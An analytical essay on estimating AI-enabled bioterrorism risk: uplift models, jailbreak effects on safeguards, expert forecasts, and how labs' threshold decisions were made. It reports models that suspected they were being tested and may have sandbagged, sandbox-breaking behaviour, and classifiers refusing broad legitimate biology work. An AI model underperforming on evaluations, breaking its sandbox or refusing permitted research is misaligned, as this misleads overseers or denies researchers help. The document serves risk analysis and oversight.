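U is the uplift, measured here as expected harm rather than a person's performance. R(x) is the expected annual harm in situation x, which can be "none" (no assistant), "pre" (the unsafeguarded variant) or "post" (the assistant with safeguards). The number of attempts a year is a, and the average damage per success is D. These correspond to N and H respectively.

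The rest concerns time. The chance that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of work is pₓ(t). T is the time that an attacker invests, which varies from person to person, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each length of attempt is. The integral, taken over all times from zero upwards, is therefore the average chance of success across impatient and persistent attackers. (In the formula for R(none), the paper prints p_pre, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

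With only two kinds of attacker, the integral becomes a weighted average. Suppose 80% of attackers give up after five weeks, with a 0.5% chance of success, and 20% carry on for 40 weeks, with a 6% chance. The average chance of success is 1.6%, and three quarters of the successes come from the persistent 20%.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how long real attackers would persist. He uses case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, research on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of experts and forecasters. As a sanity check, he looks at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimates that of the attackers who put in at least one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

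The median forecast in the survey was that a science graduate without further AI help would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining the two sets of figures, Righetti finds that people who persist for at least six months account for 85% of the expected successes. He concludes that AI would raise the overall success rate much only if it helped people who now give up after three to six months, because most novices would stop by then.

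One more equation brings in the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, and Q is the number a novice would make per week with the unsafeguarded variant. Without safeguards, r requests would therefore take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for those requests, and it varies between attackers. The equation means that two people with the same answers have the same chance of success, even if one took longer to get them.

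### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 20 attempts a year and spend 20 weeks on each. Their chance of success is 1% without AI and 4% with the unsafeguarded variant. They would make ten requests a week, but for every week of progress they spend another week getting around the safeguards. After 20 weeks, they have received answers to 100 requests and made as much progress as an unhindered user makes in ten weeks. If an unhindered user has a 1.5% chance of success after ten weeks, the novices also have a 1.5% chance after 20 weeks with the safeguards in place.

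| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.2 | – |
| Unsafeguarded variant | 4% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The safeguards use up half of the attackers' time but remove five sixths of the uplift. If each success killed 1,000 people, the assistant would add 100 expected deaths a year with safeguards and 600 without them.

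Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 40 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.20 |
| Chance without AI is 0.5% instead of 1% | 0.20 |
| Chance without AI is 1.4% instead of 1% | 0.02 |
| Chance after ten unhindered weeks is 3% instead of 1.5% | 0.40 |
| Chance after 20 unhindered weeks is 8% instead of 4% | 0.10 |

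Uplift is the difference between the chances of success with and without AI. These chances are similar, so a small error in the one without AI can change the uplift severalfold. That chance is hard to estimate. In Active Site's trial, for example, the estimate for people without AI is based on five successes.

The last row is unchanged because nobody gets 20 unhindered weeks while the safeguards work. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that brings E(r) close to zero, the chance of success rises to 4% and the uplift to 0.6. With the more capable model in the last row, the uplift would rise to 1.4. Two products can therefore look equally safe at release but pose very different risks if their safeguards fail.

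A jailbreak benchmark could help estimate E(r). If each try takes five minutes and works 2% of the time, an answer takes about four hours on average, and 100 answers take about ten working weeks, as in the example. At a 10% success rate, they would take about two weeks. This assumes that the attacker has to start again with every request. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak in 27 hours needs less than a week for all 100 answers, even if the average attack on the benchmark rarely works.

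Capability tests and trials with people help estimate p_none and p_pre, and records of misuse help estimate a. A 10-point change in a benchmark score could therefore mean a large change in risk or none, depending on the other inputs.

### Testing the assumptions

The uplift model depends on six assumptions:

1. Novices never succeed in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
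3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
5. Novices facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder than it sounds for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose the assistant leads ten more people a year to try. With safeguards, 30 attempts at 1.5% give 0.45 successes, which is 0.25 more than without AI. The increase would be 0.1 if the number of attempts hadn't changed. Entering 30 attempts in the model gives an uplift of only 0.15, because the model also adds ten attempts to the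 world without AI. The developer would have to enter 50 to get 0.25.

Using a separate attempt count for each situation would solve this. It would also show that even perfect safeguards may not bring the uplift to zero. If ten more people a year try because they expect the assistant to help, and it never does, each still has a 1% chance of success, which adds 0.1 successes a year on average. Righetti gives a reason to expect some effect like this: a person who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months' work and a 20% chance.

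The assumption that AI affects risk only through time also excludes any effect on the damage per successful attempt, such as help with the kind of planning that Aum Shinrikyo got wrong. If the assistant doubled the average damage in the example, the uplift would be 0.3 × 2D − 0.2 × D = 0.4D, four times the original figure.

Another problem is that the equation can underestimate risk when safeguards are very strong. If they used up 18 of the 20 weeks, the equation would give the attacker the same chance of success as someone who had worked for two weeks, which could be below the 1% for people without AI. The assistant would then seem to prevent attacks. In practice, the attacker would give up on it and use the internet or a more permissive model. A developer should therefore never let p_post fall below p_none. Otherwise, an imaginary reduction in risk from some attackers could cancel out real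 uplift for others.

Independence between attacks matters less for expected harm, because the average is the same whether successes come one at a time or in clusters. But one published jailbreak could help many attackers at once, so bad years would be worse than if attacks succeeded independently.

### What the developer has to show

The main claim of the safety case is that the assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold. It depends on three others:

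- The assistant could push this class of risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one identified pathway.
- The risk on that pathway stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain and the developer follows its procedures.
- The developer will keep the safeguards working for as long as the assistant is available.

The uplift model supports the middle claim. The developer must show that its tests are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it, and that its risk forecast for the coming month is below the threshold. Testers should therefore be more skilled than novices, be paid for success and own no shares in the company. They keep testing after release and can look for jailbreaks online or buy them, as an attacker might.

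If these tests predict that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues check this rule with a simulation in which attempts start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to use the better help. The one-month limit is arbitrary and the three months depend on the chosen inputs, so neither figure describes real products. The rule would be too slow for attacks that take only days, a problem the paper leaves open.

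The simulation may also be too optimistic about slow attacks, because it assumes that extra requests bring little benefit. In the worked example, a jailbreak adds 0.5 successes a year, so one that lasts a month would add about 0.04. But attackers could spend that month asking every question they can foresee and saving the answers. About nine attempts would overlap with the month, and if all nine got the full benefit, the jailbreak would add about 0.23 successes, more than five times as many. The true figure would probably be lower, since novices can't foresee everything that will go wrong.

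The claim about novices and a single pathway is perhaps the weakest part of the case. Its only listed evidence is experts' assessment of capability tests, and much of the rest also depends on experts' judgement. A developer could meet every condition for novices and still miss the risk from trained scientists, who may need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

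### Estimating a chain of steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the attack instead of the safeguards. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent a larger set of risks.
2. Divide each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
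4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to each one.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change with a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

They developed it on cyberattacks, where their categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations. They used historical data and plausibility to select only the most relevant ones, and they admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones.

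The method converts a model's measured benchmark score into a probability for the risk model, but the conversion still relies on expert opinion. For example, an expert might be asked to suppose that a particular task is the hardest a model can do at least nine times in ten, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model could write a certain kind of malware. The expert repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. If the tasks are numbered from easiest to hardest, and the expert's estimates are 20% for task 15 and 30% for task 25, a model that reaches task 20 would get about 25%.

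The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone, giving every estimate a lowest and highest plausible value and stating how confident they are that the truth lies between the two. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from these ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, because mixing them could produce a set of assumptions that no expert holds.

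For a route that requires several steps, the simulation multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. If an attacker can try several independent routes, the simulation combines their probabilities with the same formula it uses for repeated jailbreak attempts. For example, if two routes each have three steps with a 50% chance of success, the attacker has a 12.5% chance on each route and about a 23% chance of succeeding on at least one.

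Dividing a route into more steps can make the estimated chance of success too low. Righetti gives the example of a procedure with 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of error at each, which suggests that 65% of people would complete it. But someone who has completed ten steps is probably more careful than average and so less likely to fail at the 11th. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier ones. They don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

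Building one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question. The researchers therefore also had a language model play five invented security specialists, and its estimates closely followed the trends in those of one of two groups of human experts. This is some evidence that language models could reduce the work, but little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the human experts could be wrong as well.

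The two methods complement each other. Murray and colleagues estimate what attackers could do with full access to a model, which is close to p_pre, and Clymer and colleagues estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down.

### What past attacks imply

Righetti applies a similar approach to biology. He estimates the risk that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people with no direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He starts with the number of people who have a given education and enough money, then estimates how many could succeed and how many would try.

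| Central estimates without further AI help | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Other science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of these, could also manage the practical side | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Product: expected attacks a year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

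The last row adds up to 0.0077 attacks a year. He puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at about 20%, so the annual risk of such an epidemic is about 0.15%. Biologists with doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the people in the table but account for about three quarters of this risk.

The number of people who would try is the hardest figure to estimate. A database of terrorist plots involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of these people seem to have had a science degree. A researcher judged that about two graduates might have chosen an epidemic virus if they had been able to make one, which gives a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year. Righetti also considers attempts to assassinate a US president, which occur at a rate of roughly 0.1 per million Americans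 a year. His estimate for science graduates is between the two, at 0.03, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3.

Public records probably miss many attempts. They contain about eight US incidents with the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate was above ten a year. Rates also change, so an average over several decades could be far from next year's figure. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

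The records are also a poor guide to how often attempts succeed. They list 48 cases in which an individual tried to get a biological weapon, ten of them successful. But failures that nobody noticed are missing from the database, so the true success rate is probably below 21%. These missing cases make N look too low and p too high. The two errors partly cancel out when N and p are multiplied, but an assessor who takes them from different sources can't rely on that.

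No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, but this hardly narrows the range of plausible risk estimates. Even if the annual risk were 1%, there would be a 61% chance of no such attack in 50 years.

Righetti then considers a future AI system that raises the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and also helps attackers to plan. Assuming no further safeguards or defences, the annual risk rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. By the arithmetic in the table, biologists with doctorates would then account for only about a fifth of the risk. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates, and their median risks were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

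### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the total risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

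| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected closed models and mandatory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The last condition combines measures against jailbreaks, a requirement that frontier developers keep their weights private, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. If the median is right, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. That figure is for all the measures together, so the survey can't be used to tell how much of the reduction would come from AI companies and how much from DNA suppliers.

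Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A later survey gives little support for replacing 0.3% with 1.5% because of this result.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes that survey, in which 77 experts and superforecasters predicted the result of Active Site's trial and estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate of that risk was again 0.3%, although o3 had by then passed the test. The participants and the exact question differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Still, a person's answer about a hypothetical test result may be a poor guide to what they will believe once it happens.

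Virologists made the least accurate predictions about the trial. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual result was 5.2%. The groups were small, and good forecasts about one trial don't guarantee good forecasts about epidemics. But the result is a reason not to choose experts for these surveys by laboratory experience alone.

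Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double their estimate of the total risk.

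That is reasonable, because "human-caused" in this survey includes laboratory accidents, which a novice's use of a chatbot doesn't cause. The total also includes attacks by trained and state-backed attackers. For these reasons, 0.3% is not an estimate of misuse risk, and averaging it with Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers would be a mistake. The two sources also aren't independent. Righetti helped conduct the 2025 survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used its answers in his own estimates.

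### Are the numbers too precise?

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 0.15% looks like a measurement when much of it is guesswork. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency, and putting such evidence into an equation doesn't improve it. In the later survey of 77 people, the median first estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

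Multiplying uncertain numbers also widens the uncertainty. If three independent inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 50 either way, at the same level of confidence. Righetti notes that similar methods have led experts to very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have extensive data on parts and flights, but nobody has comparable data on bioterrorists.

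The best reply is that a developer who refuses to state numbers still relies on them. Suppose a company would accept no more than ten expected deaths a year from its model, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. If it releases the model, it is assuming that the model will add, on average, no more than one successful attack every 10,000 years. If the company publishes that figure, readers are likely to ask how anyone could know it. They are less likely to ask if the company says only that the risk is "acceptably low", even though it is making the same claim.

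Murray and colleagues add that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays level, its makers have to revise it, whereas almost any outcome would fit a forecast of "significant" harm. The argument is stronger for cybercrime, which happens every day, than for epidemics. For rare disasters, forecasters can only check intermediate predictions, such as those about the results of laboratory trials.

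A risk model can also be more reliable for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute level. If people attempt attacks ten times less often than Righetti believes, his two estimates fall to 0.015% and 0.1%, but the second is still about seven times the first. Because errors that change both estimates by the same factor cancel out, such comparisons can help a developer choose between safeguards or decide what to measure next. Comparisons can't show that a model is below a fixed limit on expected deaths, which depends on the absolute level. If the range of plausible values extends well above the limit, a central estimate just below it is a poor reason to release the model.

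## How the evidence is weighed for biology and chemistry

Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to worry them. When they release a model, they judge whether it meets a threshold and add safeguards if it does or might. They don't publish the number of deaths they expect the model to cause each year. The thresholds mostly concern p, the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has the model's full help. The safeguards mostly lower g, the chance of getting that help. The number of attempts (N) and the harm from each success (H) matter mainly earlier, when a company chooses which threats to set thresholds for.

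OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to reduce the risks during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In biology, High means that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as OpenAI put it when it released GPT-5. Critical means that a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole process without people.

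### Anthropic's two kinds of weapon

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, the attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons, they are better resourced, such as teams with expert backing, and the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. Anthropic calls this second threat model inherently uncertain.

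The two judgements depend on different kinds of evidence. For known weapons, Anthropic accepts that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry and that many people used it. Its argument therefore depends on the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include classifiers tested through bug bounties, fixes for known jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic rates the risk as "very low but not negligible".

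That rating also covers weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which have only the lighter ASL-2 protections, mainly training to refuse and channels for reporting flaws. The argument for these models depends on their lower ability, and it applies less well to skilled users because someone like a trained virologist may need only a little help. The researcher who planned changes to bird flu used this weaker class of model.

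Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups develop novel weapons, or give novices enough help to do so. Its summary lists continued capability testing as the only current precaution against this threat, although the classifiers on Opus 4.6 would presumably block some relevant requests. Anthropic rates the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic rates novel weapons as the greater risk, even though it thinks the model can't yet help make them. This makes sense if novel weapons could kill enough people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths has the same expected toll as a 1 in 10 chance of 100,000 deaths. But claims about novel weapons are harder to test than claims about known ones, because there are no past attacks or laboratory trials to check them against.

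The two conclusions could also fail for different reasons. A published universal jailbreak for Opus 4.6 would immediately undermine the argument about known weapons. It would not affect the argument about novel weapons, which depends on the model being unable to help much even if it answered everything. A more capable model would undermine the argument about novel weapons but not the one about known weapons.

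#### Jailbreaks that anyone can copy

Anthropic separately considers highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known, including how available they are and how it fixes them. Testers had already found several universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of its classifiers, so Anthropic can't argue that none exist, but it can argue that a novice is unlikely to find one alone and that it will notice and fix any that becomes widely available.

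This priority makes sense when the threat is a lone novice, who depends on what others publish. It works less well for groups such as Boko Haram, whose members may teach each other jailbreaks that never appear on the websites Anthropic searches.

#### Compared with what?

Anthropic has committed to estimating both the risk its models add beyond that from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is meant to account for the many small additions to risk that no company counts. However, the summary gives only one rating per threat, so it doesn't show how much the two estimates differ.

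Anthropic also concludes that its development and deployment of AI pass a "societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. This conclusion is harder to check than the risk ratings. A company that counts its own success as a public benefit can justify more risk than an outsider who doubts that benefit could.

### The November decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

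Anthropic assessed the risk of novel weapons again when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and the widely available Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

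The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used Mythos to work on one of two scientific problems, probably chosen as harmless stand-ins, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would take 15 working days. They had estimated 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

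At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, so Mythos may have made the work seven or eight times as fast. But this estimate relies on graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken without the model, not on a control group. The participants' own opinions are even weaker evidence, since such opinions changed within weeks in Active Site's trial.

The main evidence that the model hasn't crossed the threshold is the low quality of the proposals. None scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. If a plan can't work, producing it in two days instead of 15 doesn't raise p. Still, an expert team could discard the bad ideas and use the time it saved to try others.

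Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but objects that nobody knows what score would have counted as crossing it. This is a strong objection, because without a stated limit each new model can look like a modest step up from the last, and Anthropic never has to explain why it set no limit. If a feasibility score of 3 is acceptable, the company could say in advance whether 5 would be. Mowshowitz also doubts that the exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

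The results may also be too low. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that acts differently during tests could, deliberately or not, show less ability than it has.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks despite the decision that the CB-2 threshold was not crossed, and users get a response from Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's restrictions are therefore broader than that decision alone would suggest.

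### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol High for biological and chemical capabilities. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little on the Critical-level tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others.

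Sequitur's test resembled a whole project more closely than an exam does. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. The model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its results, work that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have.

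OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for a concerning result on this test. A large improvement can therefore worry its reviewers, but no published rule links it to a decision.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether an unsafeguarded variant would suggest dangerous ideas. They concluded that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who doesn't know what to look for, so the result is reassuring about that kind of attacker. It is weaker evidence about the Critical level, which concerns experts, because an expert attacker would ask better questions, supply part of the idea and push the model when it gave a dull answer.

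Turner describes two more new tests. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised these results, so Bio-Probe tests scientific judgement better than many exams do. But 21 results are too few for a precise score. If a model got 15 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. In the other test, EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders score each method's novelty and performance separately.

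#### Why the results disagree

Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation for the mixed results is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found more signs that this model recognised tests than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. A simpler explanation is that answering exam questions, inventing threats and running a simulated laboratory are different skills, and a model can improve at one without improving at the others. The published results can't rule out either explanation, so a small drop in a score is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

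The disagreement had little effect on the High rating. OpenAI already treated its previous flagship as High, and a few points either way would not have changed the safeguards this level requires. The results would matter much more for a decision about the Critical rating. OpenAI has begun to prepare for that level in biology and is developing four representative scenarios for a more detailed analysis.

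For a High model, changes in the safeguards probably affect the risk more than small changes in test scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse. SecureBio also found that refusals were missing behind the classifiers. Both findings are reasons to test safeguards again for each release, even if the model's biology scores have barely changed.

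### Google DeepMind, and the decisions compared

Google DeepMind uses a similar system of "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one. The threshold gives the company time to run slower tests and prepare safeguards before a model, or its successor, reaches the level. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

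The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI reached the decisions described above.

| Decision | Threshold or threat | Main evidence | Outside testers | Conclusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Known weapons, attackers with limited resources | Knowledge tests, red-teaming, searches for public jailbreaks | Bug bounty participants | Risk very low but not negligible | ASL-3, including classifiers and protection of the weights |
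| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Novel weapons, moderately resourced attackers | Capability tests | None named in the summary | Risk low but very uncertain | Continued testing of capabilities |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | CB-2, novel weapons | 16-hour projects by people with the model | AISI, Frontier Design and METR, not necessarily on biology | Not crossed | Most biology research blocked in Fable, vetted access to Mythos |
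| OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High, meaningful help to novices | Tests for both levels, a simulated laboratory, two experts | SecureBio and Sequitur Research | High | Trained refusals, classifiers, vetted access |

These conclusions are all qualitative, and the companies define their levels differently. "Low" at Anthropic describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, while "High" at OpenAI describes what the model can do. The two ratings are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's model is more dangerous.

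### Safeguards before proof

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It did the same with GPT-5 soon afterwards. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 that spring after small, largely inconclusive trials. Under this approach, often summarised as "cannot rule out", a company adds safeguards when it can't show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

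OpenAI has defended this approach on the grounds that waiting for a biological attack before choosing safeguards would be unacceptable, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*. The reasoning can be put as a simple condition. Safeguards are worth having if

q × A > C

where q is the chance that the model gives serious uplift, A is the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is the harm they do by blocking legitimate work. In the invented example from the uplift model, safeguards reduced the deaths added each year from 600 to 100, so A is 500. If there is only a 10% chance that the model gives that much help, the safeguards still prevent 50 expected deaths a year. The developer doesn't need to prove uplift, but it does need some idea of C.

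Even a trial as large as Active Site's could easily miss a doubling of novices' success rate, and companies release stronger models before the results come out. If a rule required a statistically significant result before safeguards were added, companies would in practice release every model without them and learn the risk only later.

Of the two possible mistakes, making a classifier too strict is also easier to undo. A company can loosen the classifier within days, but it can't take back advice that an attacker has already saved.

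#### What researchers lose

Safeguards also burden legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the first Fable's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users and includes interventions for cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. A virologist may run into the safeguards every day, even if someone who uses Claude to write letters never notices them.

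Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable refused a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. He still defends the design, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the same model without safeguards. Realistically, everyone would otherwise have kept using the older Opus model for every request, instead of falling back on it for a small share of them.

This is a good reply to people who say that Fable is worse than nothing, since biologists lose nothing they had before. But it doesn't show that the classifiers have the right scope. If narrower classifiers would stop the same attackers, the extra refusals delay research for no benefit. Anthropic's figures suggest that the earlier classifiers could have been somewhat narrower. The company reports about 40% fewer biology blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are equally robust,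 though the second claim is harder for outsiders to check.

A company that keeps a safeguard for as long as it "cannot rule out" uplift will never remove it, because no trial can show that uplift is exactly zero. A company under commercial pressure, however, is tempted to relax safeguards too early. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

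The company may have had good reasons to lower the rating. New evidence could show that a model is less useful to novices than the company had feared, as the results of Active Site's trial might suggest. But a company that raises a rating because it can't rule out a danger should also say what would allow it to rule that danger out. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it later lowered the rating because of new evidence or because customers complained.

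### Trusted access

Companies can reduce the burden of restrictions on researchers by giving vetted users a less restricted version of a model. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 for biology and drug development on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in the limits on its answers and in who can use it. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

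Applicants to OpenAI's scheme need a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and controls over who can use it. OpenAI also verifies companies and offers government bodies a separate route for approved work such as biodefence. Customers must have qualified people review the model's results before using them in experiments or publications. Anthropic has a comparable scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, where organisations can apply to use Mythos.

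OpenAI's tests show how much refusals can affect a score. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as wrong and each model's most common answer over 32 attempts used for scoring, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives roughly 89% and 86%, as one would expect from models with the same weights, so the gap in the original scores doesn't show that the newer model knows more biology.

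Because refusals might hide ability, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is a cautious assumption, since GPT-Rosalind-6 would probably have got some of those questions wrong. The model's adjusted score was 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High capability. With this adjustment, it passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, so OpenAI kept the High rating.

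#### How vetting changes the estimate

For vetted users, g is close to 1 for much dual-use work, but these users are few and most are who they claim to be. An assessor therefore has to calculate their risk separately and add it to the risk from the public.

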